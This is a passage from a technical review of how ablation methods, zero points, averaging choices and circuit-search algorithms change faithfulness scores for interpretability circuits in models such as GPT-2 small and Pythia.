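Li and Janson distinguish two ways a substitute can hurt performance. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing introduces false information, which makes the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or leaves it with contradictory signals.

Ablating the same component can give very different results depending on whether the ablation only deletes the component's information or replaces it with wrong information. For example, a model might have two possible inputs and rely on one component to tell them apart. If the ablation only deletes the component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of 50%, and the KL divergence from its original output is log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the component's activity from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

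Miller and colleagues found a real example in a circuit from Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, which is chance. Resample-ablating it gave 0%, because the substitute prompt always named a player of a different sport and the model answered with that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, far below its score under mean ablation. This doesn't refute the original work on the circuit, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every part the task needs.

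Spoofing gets worse when the two prompts don't line up word for word. An IOI prompt and its ABC version differ only in the names, so a substitute taken from the ABC version fits its surroundings, but a prompt from another template may have a verb where the original has a name. Li and Janson found that resampling from random prompts did relatively little harm on Greater-Than, where all prompts share one template, and much more on IOI. For some tasks no well-matched prompt exists. Inserting "not" into a sentence shifts every later word by one position, and swapping two sentences changes the word at almost every position.

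### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's answer is to use the least harmful constant. To ablate a component A, they replace its activity with

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, and M_A(x, a) is its output when A has the fixed value a. L is the KL divergence between the two, and E is the average over the task's prompts. So a* is the fixed value that keeps the model's outputs closest to the originals on average, and it carries no information about the particular prompt. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

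In theory, no substitute that ignores the prompt gives a lower expected loss than a*. Since a* is the constant with the lowest expected loss, it does at least as well as zero or the mean. Resampling from an unrelated prompt draws the value at random, so its expected loss is an average over many constants, none of which does better than a*. Because a* deletes as much information as these methods do, any further loss they cause must come from spoofing. In a linear model with squared error as the loss, a* is the mean, so optimal ablation can be seen as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear models.

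They tested this on IOI by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn. The loss gap is the divergence from the full model's output that an ablation causes. The right-hand column compares the optimal gap with each of the others for the median component.

| Substitute | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this one (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Random IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
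| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Mean over prompts with new names | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Same prompt with new names | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For a typical component, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation comes from the substituted value. For the median component, changing only the names does almost as well as using the optimal constant. But the average gap from changing names is over eight times as large, so a few components must account for most of the difference.

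The choice of ablation also affects the loss gap of whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits with 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges under several ablations. The loss gap with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with name-changed prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with random IOI prompts. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit that they found of the same size as the hand-built IOI circuit had a 29% lower loss gap than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built one had gaps 84–85% lower.

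Li and Janson count this in their method's favour because people who had studied the model closely chose the hand-built circuit. Their argument depends on the hand-built circuit being about right, which a faithfulness test is partly meant to check.

The fitted constants may also overstate the circuit's faithfulness. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. But the Backup Name Movers make such mechanisms hard to dismiss in GPT-2 small. And if a component always carries strong, specific information, there may be no neutral value to replace it with. Optimal ablation seems best suited to showing how well a circuit could perform with the least disruptive background, and is weaker evidence that the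 intact model works that way.

### The IOI circuit scored again

Miller and colleagues re-scored the IOI circuit under different ablations. For their main comparisons, they averaged over 100 ABC prompts, whereas the original test averaged over about seven per template.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of averaging over them | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only for nodes |
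| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Consistently lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Steadily higher |

Some combinations give scores above 100%, and others give scores below 0%, which means the circuit favours the wrong name. The combination that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, which specifies edges at particular positions, has a median score well over 100%, so the circuit they described overshoots the model. The 87% figure is for a looser version with extra connections.

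The node test and the edge test keep the same heads, but the edge test also cuts the connections between them that the diagram omits. Cutting these connections raises the score, so on balance they must lower the logit difference. A complete account of how GPT-2 small does the task would have to include them.

The effect of the reference set probably has the same cause as the gap between resampling and averaging. Resampling is like averaging over one prompt. An average over seven prompts still contains traces of particular names, which can push the model towards particular wrong answers, and an average over 100 contains much weaker traces. In a linear model these pushes would cancel over many draws, as they did in the example with a score of 4.0. The steady rise suggests that they don't cancel in GPT-2 small.

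None of these effects can be used to correct the scores of other circuits. On the Docstring circuit, which comes from a four-layer model without MLPs, Miller and colleagues found that respecting the specified token positions lowered the score, the reverse of the IOI result. They infer that the circuit does significant computation at positions its discoverers left out. The circuit also scored much better under edge ablation with averages than under edge ablation with resampling. If the discoverers had used one of these tests instead of their own, they might have trusted the circuit much more or much less.

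### A model whose correct circuit is known

Nobody can check which of these scores is closest to the truth for GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because the program is known, the role of every part of the transformer is also known.

One of their models computes, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The model has two layers, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's attention head.

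The dispute is over one edge, which runs from the input directly to that head. The head uses this edge only to get the position of each letter, which doesn't depend on what the letters are. Resampling from another input replaces this information with an identical copy, and the model still works perfectly. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the model fails. So the edge belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, even though researchers know everything about the program.

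In 2023, Conmy and colleagues had used the model to test three algorithms that search for circuits. They defined the correct circuit as the edges necessary under zero ablation, but the algorithms used resampling or approximations of it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges necessary under resampling, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Much of the apparent failure had come from testing the algorithms against a circuit defined by a different ablation method.

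### When circuits seem to specialise

Ablation can also affect conclusions about how a model divides up its work. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use different circuits for common and rare words. They used a copying task in which the model should produce D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition with words from all four. They then ran a search algorithm on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples per condition for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

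Circuits from different bands shared somewhat fewer edges than circuits from the same band, which looked like specialisation. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the core of edges common to all five conditions, added the edges that the search had found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. Specialised edges should help their own band much more than the others. The table gives the gain on the edges' own band, then the average gain on the other bands.

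| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 | 0.115 / 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.427 / 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

Under resampling, the edges helped their own band slightly more in every model, and each difference was statistically significant. Under zero ablation, the difference almost vanished, and it changed sign in two models. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling produced the small advantage.

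The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. Zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near chance, which left almost no gain to compare. Pythia-160M is the most informative case, since its edges still helped under zero ablation and did so equally for all bands. With mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was larger than under resampling, at roughly 0.05 to 0.07, and was not significant only because the results varied so much. The shared core also scored close to zero in those models. But the broader claim, that common and rare words don't have separate mechanisms, holds up without this comparison, because even under resampling the supposedly specialised edges helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own.

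The study also shows how much the score can depend on whether the test ablates edges or whole components. A source-level test keeps all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, while an edge-level test keeps only the selected edges. The shared core had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99 at source level, depending on the model, and 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 0.85 higher at source level, so most of it came from edges that the search had not selected. The source-level score alone would make the core look nearly sufficient in that model.

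Here the looser test gives the higher score, but for the IOI circuit it gave the lower one, so researchers can't assume that a looser test will raise the score. The extra connections help with copying in the Pythia models, but on balance they reduce the logit difference in GPT-2 small.

### Do different scores contradict each other?

Miller and colleagues roughly hold that different ablations measure different things, so their results needn't agree. If the IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, they recommend zero ablation. If it only has to pick the right name once the context calls for one, they recommend mean ablation over prompts that also call for a name.

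This is convincing where the ablations preserve different information. In the earlier example, 60% is the circuit's share with nothing else running, and 85% is its share with the constant background left on. The disputed edge in the Tracr model is a similar case, because whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out a letter's position is part of the task.

Other differences are harder to explain as differences in the question being asked. Averaging over seven prompts instead of 100 just gives a noisier estimate of the same average. Researchers also don't set out to learn how GPT-2 small behaves when a head has a value that it never takes in practice. If Li and Janson are right that most of the usual loss comes from spoofing, much of the disagreement between scores is a side effect of the substituted values. A researcher could also see a low score, try another ablation,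 and then find a question that fits the better score, so the argument that ablation defines the question works only if the researcher chose the question first.

### What the circuit settles and what stays open

The description of a circuit fixes some of the six choices. The granularity of the ablation should match the units in the description. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for a circuit specified as a set of edges, and a position-specific test for one specified with token positions. By the same logic, a circuit specified only as a list of heads calls for node ablation. Which set to ablate depends on the claim. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and ablating the circuit itself tests whether the model needs it.

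Researchers still have to choose the substitute value, the reference prompts and, to some extent, the direction. For a task like IOI, a sensible default is mean ablation over a large set of prompts that lack the task information but share everything else, with resampling from the same prompts as a check. If the two scores are close, the result probably doesn't depend on an unrealistic average or on false information from single prompts. If they are far apart, researchers should find out why before publishing either one. Zero ablation makes sense when the circuit is also supposed to supply the constant background.

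It also helps to ablate a few components that the circuit supposedly needs and confirm that performance falls. A check like this exposed the fault in Wang and colleagues' first reference prompts.

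## Setting the zero point and averaging over prompts

After choosing the prompts, the output measure and the ablation, a researcher has two scores for every prompt, one from the model and one from the circuit. To turn these scores into a single percentage, the researcher has to decide which score counts as 0% and whether to average over the prompts before or after dividing. Depending on these decisions, the same circuit can get a fairly high percentage or a negative one.

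### One gap on three scales

Papers mostly use two formulas. With M for the model's score, C for the circuit's score and Z for the zero point, they are:

- share of the model's score: C / M
- share of the distance from the zero point: (C − Z) / (M − Z)

Setting Z to 0 turns the longer formula into the shorter one. Wang and colleagues used the shorter formula to get their 87% for the IOI circuit. Their measure is a logit difference, so their zero point is where the two names have equal logits.

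Suppose the model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3.

| Zero point | Calculation | Circuit's percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| 2 | (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) | 50% |
| −4 | (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) | 87.5% |

The circuit scores 1 below the model in every row. The percentage changes because 1 is a quarter of 4, half of 2 and an eighth of 8. A circuit that overshoots to 5 would get 125%, 150% and 112.5% with the same three zero points. The further the zero point is from the model's score, the closer every circuit, good or bad, gets to 100%.

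### Zero points in use

| Zero point | Question that the percentage answers |
|---|---|
| A tie between two answers | How much of the model's preference for the right answer does the circuit have? |
| Everything ablated | How much does the circuit supply of what the whole model adds to the ablated background? |
| Corrupted prompt | How much of the change in output between two prompts does the circuit produce? |
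| One group of components ablated | How much of the group's contribution do the chosen members supply? |
| Shuffled labels | How much better is the explanation than assuming that the model's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs? |
| Constant guess | How much better is the explanation than knowing only how common each answer is? |

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, sets the zero point at the performance of the model with every component ablated. So does *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which compares how models process images and text. This zero point depends on the type of ablation. In Miller and colleagues' sports-recall test, it was about 33% with mean ablation and 0% with resample ablation. If the full model were always right and a circuit were right 60% of the time, the circuit's faithfulness would be 40% with a zero point of 33%, and 60% with a zero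 point of 0%.

A corrupted prompt is an altered version of the real prompt that lacks the information the task needs. Wu and colleagues run the full model on it and use that score as the zero point. Ablating every edge reproduces this run, and so gives the same zero point, if the substitute values also come from the corrupted prompt, but the zero point can be different if those values are zeros or averages.

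The zero point also depends on whether the corrupted prompt has a right answer of its own. The ABC prompts for IOI contain neither "Mary" nor "John", so the logit difference between those names should average about 0, and the two formulas should nearly agree. But if a researcher swaps the names so that "John" becomes the right answer, a model that scores 4 on the real prompts will score about −4 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with no preference between the names would then get (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 50%, even though it can't do the task. *Same Task, Different Circuits* takes its substitute values from prompts with a different answer and compares the logits of the two answers, so its zero point probably tends to be below a logit difference of 0.

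Some researchers set the zero point by ablating only one kind of component. Hsu and colleagues, whose circuits consist of attention heads, use the model's score with all its heads ablated. The zero point can also come from ablating a smaller set of heads. Suppose ablating ten heads lowers the model's score from 4 to 2, and leaving three of them on keeps it at 3. Those three supply 50% of what the ten contribute, but the model still has 75% of its original score, so readers need to know which zero point a percentage uses.

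### A circuit at 78.4% that prefers the other answer

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, chose their zero point to isolate one step of a task. They gave Gemma-2 (9B) prompts like "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the answer that fits the pattern is 7. They wanted to explain how the model learns to add the extra 1, not how it adds 3 and 3, so their zero point is the model's score on a matching prompt with ordinary sums, which requires addition but not the extra 1.

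Their measure is the logit of the ordinary answer (6) minus the logit of the off-by-one answer (7), so a lower score means a stronger preference for 7:

- model on ordinary sums (the zero point): 7.17
- model on off-by-one sums: −1.26
- circuit of 18 heads on off-by-one sums: 0.56

The off-by-one examples shift the model's score by 7.17 + 1.26 = 8.43. The circuit's score is 7.17 − 0.56 = 6.61 from the zero point, so the circuit recovers 6.61 / 8.43 = 78.4%.

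But the circuit's score is still positive, so on average it gives 6 a higher logit than 7, while the full model gives 7 the higher logit. If a tie were the zero point, the same circuit would score 0.56 / −1.26 = −44%. On Ye and colleagues' scale, a tie scores 7.17 / 8.43 = 85%, so a circuit that scores below 85% still gives the ordinary answer the higher logit on average. The 78.4% fairly measures how much of the shift the circuit produces, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the circuit can do the task.

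Ye and colleagues then looked for missing heads by adding the others one at a time. Six raised the score by more than 1.5 points each, and adding all six brought it to 89%, enough to make the circuit prefer 7. One head lowered the score, and adding it along with the six gave 82%, so the circuit preferred 6 again. This head has the same attention pattern as the heads that carry the extra 1, so it may well be part of the mechanism, but a researcher who kept only the heads that raise the score would leave it out.

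### An explanation worse than a constant guess

Redwood Research studied a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced. The researchers tested their explanation of the model with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. They measured the model's loss, which is lower when the model performs better, and reported the percentage of loss recovered. The full model had a loss of 0.0003, which rose to 1.22 under the most detailed version of the explanation.

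Shuffling the correct labels among the strings gave a loss of 4.30, which sets the zero point. The explanation therefore recovers (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 72% of the loss.

Only 26% of the strings are balanced. A rule that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of 0.573, less than half that of the explanation. With this constant guess as the zero point, the explanation gets (0.573 − 1.22) / (0.573 − 0.0003) = −113%. Simpler versions of the explanation do better, but their scores drop a lot too:

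| Version of the explanation | Loss | Zero point: shuffled labels | Zero point: constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads and the test each one carries out | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| The same, with a cruder test for two of the heads | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| Most detailed version | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

Shuffling gives such a high loss because the model is almost certain of every answer. After the shuffle, its answer disagrees with the label on 39% of the strings, and each disagreement gives a loss of about 11, meaning the model assigns the labelled answer a probability of about 1 in 60,000. Setting the zero point at such a high loss makes the differences between explanations look small.

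The researchers knew that shuffled labels give a higher loss than a sensible guess made with no information. They used shuffled labels anyway because they wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses. Someone with no explanation could only propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and shuffling the labels gives the loss we would expect if that were true.

One of the researchers later pointed out that the explanation does worse than a constant guess, and conceded that the results should probably have included this comparison. The researcher still considered the result meaningful, because causal scrubbing leaves the model as confident as before, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. The researcher thought that making the outputs less confident, by rescaling them in the same way for every string, would probably bring the loss well below that of a constant guess, but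 didn't report testing this. Another commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification.

The accuracy figures support the defence. Under the most detailed explanation, the model classifies 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced" and 61% for shuffled labels, so the explanation does capture something about which strings are balanced. But the comparison with a constant guess is simple to calculate, and including it would have stopped readers from taking 72% to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the model's success.

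### Scores above 100% and below 0%

Both formulas can give percentages below 0 or above 100. A circuit scores above 100% when its logit difference in favor of the right answer is larger than the model's, often because it leaves out components that reduce that difference. Suppose some heads add 6 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, so the model's logit difference is 4. If a logit difference of 0 counts as 0%, a circuit made up of the heads that add gets 150%, and one made up of the heads that subtract gets −50%. A circuit can also score below 0% because the ablation inserts misleading information.

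*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies sentences that readers tend to misread at first. It reports a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, for one circuit, and 0.07 and 0.23 for others. According to the paper, the 0.07 suggests that the circuit needs many more parts. The 3.48 is harder to interpret, and it can't be read as the share of the mechanism that the circuit captures.

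Extreme faithfulness scores are also common when the model's score is close to the zero point. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about marketing. They measured the output as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. Their corrupted prompt keeps the options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

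| | Model | Model on corrupted prompt | Circuit | Usual score | Wu and Barez's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 215% | 0% |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 132% | 68% |
| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −157% | 0% |

On question 1, the model's score is 0.12 from the zero point, so an overshoot of 0.14 more than doubles the percentage. On question 2, the model does better without the question than with it, so M − Z is negative. The circuit does worse than the model does on either prompt, but the usual formula gives it 132%.

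Wu and Barez propose a different score:

1 − min( |M − C| / |M − Z|, 1 )

It gives a perfect circuit 100%, treats an overshoot like a shortfall of the same size, and stays between 0% and 100%. But all sufficiently bad circuits get the same score. Questions 1 and 3 both get 0%, although one circuit slightly outperforms the model and the other ranks the wrong answers above the right ones. Uninformative circuits also average above 0%. On multiple-choice questions, random circuits average about 10–20%, because a few happen to come close to the model and the negative scores that would offset these now count as 0.

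Redwood's researchers call the percentage of loss recovered "not very meaningful as a fraction" because it can be negative or exceed 100%. They describe it as an aid for comparing losses, but say that an explanation closer to 100% gives predictions more consistent with the model's. A score of 72% therefore doesn't mean that researchers have found 72% of the mechanism.

If a score can exceed 100%, researchers also have to decide whether 130% is better than 100%. *MIB* has two measures, both averaged over circuit sizes. One treats higher scores as better, and the other treats scores closer to 100% as better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests the first for finding circuits that make the model perform well, and recommends the second for explaining the full algorithm, including when the model behaves badly. If faithfulness means matching the model, the second measure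 is the right one, and a circuit at 130% is as far off as one at 70%.

### Averaging first or dividing first

Suppose there are two prompts and the zero point is a tie.

| | Model | Circuit | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Averaging the scores and then dividing (the ratio of means) gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%, so the circuit appears to fall slightly short. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging the percentages (the mean of ratios) gives 137.5%, so the circuit appears to overshoot by more than a third.

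The ratio of means also averages the two percentages, but weights each by the model's score: (4 × 75% + 0.5 × 200%) / 4.5 = 89%. The mean of ratios weights them equally, so a prompt on which the model barely has a preference counts as much as one on which it has a strong preference.

Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues divided first for the same IOI circuit and got substantially higher percentages. Both methods are still in use. Hsu and colleagues average first, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* divides first. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models distinguish living from non-living things, also divides first and picks the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic errors, divides first and adds edges until the average falls between 99% and 101%. A few prompts with very large percentages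 could bring a mediocre circuit's average into that narrow range.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for averaging over prompts before dividing. The first is that search algorithms usually rank edges by their average effect over all the prompts, so the circuit they find is meant to explain the model's total behaviour, which the ratio of means measures. They admit that a researcher could change the ranking to suit the mean of ratios, so this reason is not decisive by itself. The second is that huge percentages from small denominators shouldn't dominate the result, which seems right for a headline figure. But averaging first can also hide real failures. If the model scores 4 on both of two prompts and the circuit scores 7 and 1, the circuit is off by 3 each time but gets 100%, as it also would if we divided first.

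### How much the IOI scores vary

The IOI circuit's scores vary widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts can span as much as 50 percentage points, and several prompts have scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A single score of 20,000% in a set of 100 prompts adds about 200 percentage points to the mean of ratios. On the 0.7% of prompts where GPT-2 small favours the wrong name, the denominator is negative, so a circuit that gives the right answer gets a negative score.

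Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit's scores should also vary little across prompts, because otherwise its average may come partly from very high and very low scores that cancel out. They found large variation in the Docstring circuit's scores as well.

Researchers have several ways to deal with this variation. To compare them, suppose a circuit has the following scores on five prompts, with a tie as the zero point:

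| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Circuit | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Circuit / model | 80% | 125% | 75% | 33% | 2,100% |
| Absolute gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | 483% |
| Ratio of means | 94% |
| Median ratio | 80% |
| 100% minus the average gap as a share of the model's average | 57% |
| Average of Wu and Barez's score | 53% |
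| Largest gap | 2 |

The median isn't affected by the 2,100%, but it wouldn't reflect a serious failure on a minority of prompts. A circuit could have a median faithfulness of 95% and fail completely on 40% of the prompts.

Shi and colleagues take the absolute or squared difference between circuit and model on each prompt and then average, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out. Here, the absolute gaps show that the circuit is less faithful than the 94% suggests. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps. The result needs no zero point, but it is in units of logits, so readers need the model's own score to tell whether an average gap of 1.4 is large. Wu and Barez's score gives a similar result in this example, but it counts prompt 5 as a total failure only because the model had almost no preference there.

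Miller and colleagues encourage researchers to report the worst case alongside the average. The worst percentage is a poor measure of the worst case because it will often come from a prompt with a tiny denominator. The largest gap avoids that problem but tends to grow with the number of prompts. A high percentile of the gap, such as the value that 95% of the prompts stay below, would be more stable.

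Zhang and colleagues avoid the division by checking on each prompt whether the circuit picks the same answer as the model from a fixed list of candidates. They report agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. This check produced their finding that the IOI circuit reproduces few of the model's errors. Like accuracy, it doesn't measure how strongly the circuit and the model prefer their answers, so it works best alongside a measure of the gap.

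A paper could reasonably report the ratio of means as its main number, along with the average absolute gap and the raw scores of the model, the circuit and the zero point. Readers could then recalculate the percentage with any other zero point.

### Why Redwood still compares averages

Redwood's researchers considered comparing the whole distribution of outputs but chose to compare average losses. They reasoned that noise may drive part of a model's behaviour, and an explanation that had to match every output would have to account for that noise too. Even a model with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would then need a detailed explanation.

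A reader objected that an explanation can match a model's average loss and still get nearly every output wrong. Suppose a model's outputs follow a sine wave, and the researcher measures squared error on data where the right answer is always 0. An explanation that predicts a cosine wave has the same average error, so it recovers 100% of the loss. Redwood's researchers replied that the measure should fit the question, so someone who wants to know why the model produces a sine wave should measure the distance from a sine wave. They added that even an explanation that matches every output can leave out parts of the model that cancel each other. They advised trying several measures, since an explanation that does well on only one of them has probably been fitted to it.

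The argument about noise is convincing for small, random differences, such as those caused by particular names. It is weaker when the differences follow a pattern, as they do for the IOI circuit, where they vary with name order and repeated names. Sorting the differences by template, name order and the model's confidence would show whether an average hides noise or something the circuit leaves out.

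## Scoring circuits that a search algorithm has found

Wang and colleagues picked the heads of the IOI circuit by hand, over many experiments. Most recent circuits come from algorithms that score and rank every part of a model, and the researcher chooses how many of the top-ranked parts to keep. A circuit that keeps all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small scores 100% because it is the whole model. A faithfulness percentage for a circuit found this way therefore means little unless the circuit's size is reported with it.

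### How an algorithm ranks and keeps edges

The most direct way to measure an edge's importance is to run the model on a real prompt, swap in that edge's activity from a corrupted prompt, and see how much the output changes. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automated this. It works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time and permanently removing each edge whose swap changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. ACDC needs a separate run for each edge it tests, so it takes longer on larger models, which have more edges and slower runs.

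Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every swap at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ − z) · g

Here z is u's output on the real prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges.

EAP can misscore an edge because it relies on a gradient, which describes only small changes. Suppose the loss falls by 3 for each unit of an edge's activity up to 2 units and is flat after that. If the activity is 4 on the real prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, swapping in the corrupted value raises the loss by 6. But the slope at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

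EAP-IG, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With five steps, the points in this example are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slope is −3 at the first two and zero at the others, an average of −1.2, so the score is (0 − 4) × −1.2 = 4.8. That is much closer to the true effect of 6. The whole search then goes as follows:

1. Prepare pairs of real and corrupted prompts, and choose an output measure.
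2. Score every edge with EAP-IG over all the pairs.
3. Start at the output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest score, ignoring its sign, from among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. Stop at n edges.
4. Delete any component that has no incoming or no outgoing edges left.
5. Run the real prompts with corrupted activity on every edge outside the circuit, and calculate the faithfulness.
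6. Repeat for other values of n.

The target in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* is a circuit that contains 1–2% of the model's edges and recovers at least 85% of its performance. In GPT-2 small, 1–2% is roughly 325 to 650 edges. The 85% threshold is a convention, and some later studies also use it.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were generally at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was large for subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads that EAP selected had no inputs within the circuit, so step 4 deleted them, and at 100 and 200 edges it deleted the whole circuit. EAP also missed the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP, which was essential.

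EAP-IG also has limits. On IOI, with logit difference as the measure, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from the exact effect of each swap soon passed 0.8. On a category task, where "gems" should follow "diamonds, and other", a version of EAP-IG that uses KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, and the exact method did worse. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* cautions that this circuit may have scored well by leaving out heads that lower the model's performance.

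### Overlap with a published circuit

Researchers have also judged search algorithms by how many components of a hand-found circuit they recover. EAP does well on this test, but its circuits can be unfaithful. An overlap score counts every component equally, so a circuit can have nearly all the right ones and still be unfaithful because it lacks one essential edge. The hand-found circuit may also have errors, so a search that found exactly the 26 IOI heads would omit any components that Wang and colleagues missed.

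*Have Faith in Faithfulness* measured how node overlap relates to faithfulness by running each task's circuit on the other tasks. The correlation was high, at 0.86, partly because circuits with almost nothing in common usually fail on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for categories and a circuit for naming the country of a capital city had a node overlap of 0.58 on the Jaccard index. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. No overlap measure of this kind can predict both results, because it gives the same number in either direction. Researchers still have to run a circuit on a task to find out whether it works.

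### Two ways to measure the area

Plotting faithfulness against circuit size gives a curve, which shows far more than a single percentage. To compare search methods, *MIB* reduces the curve to an area. It tests each method's circuits at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, joins the points with straight lines, and calculates one of two numbers. With f(k) as the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, they are:

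- circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, the area under the curve, where higher is better
- circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, where 0 is best

To put different kinds of circuit on the same scale, *MIB* counts a whole node as all its outgoing edges. If a node's output has d dimensions, keeping one dimension counts as 1/d of those edges.

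An invented example with four sizes shows how the two measures differ:

| | 0% of edges | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ranking B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Ranking C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For ranking B, the CPR is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.30. A and B differ only at 50%, where B's circuit gets twice the model's score. The overshoot raises B's CPR by 0.40 and worsens its CMD by the same amount. Ranking C's circuits aren't useful until they include more than half the model, but its CPR is still 0.25. Random rankings do about as well as C, with a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 on *MIB*.

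*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) points out two flaws in CPR. It has no upper limit, so an overshoot at one size can make up for a shortfall at another. It also gives little weight to small circuits. Seven of the ten sizes are at or below 10% of the edges, but that range accounts for only a tenth of the area, while the range from 50% to 100% accounts for half. A circuit with 1–2% of the edges, the size most researchers want, therefore hardly affects the score. CMD also gives little weight to small circuits.

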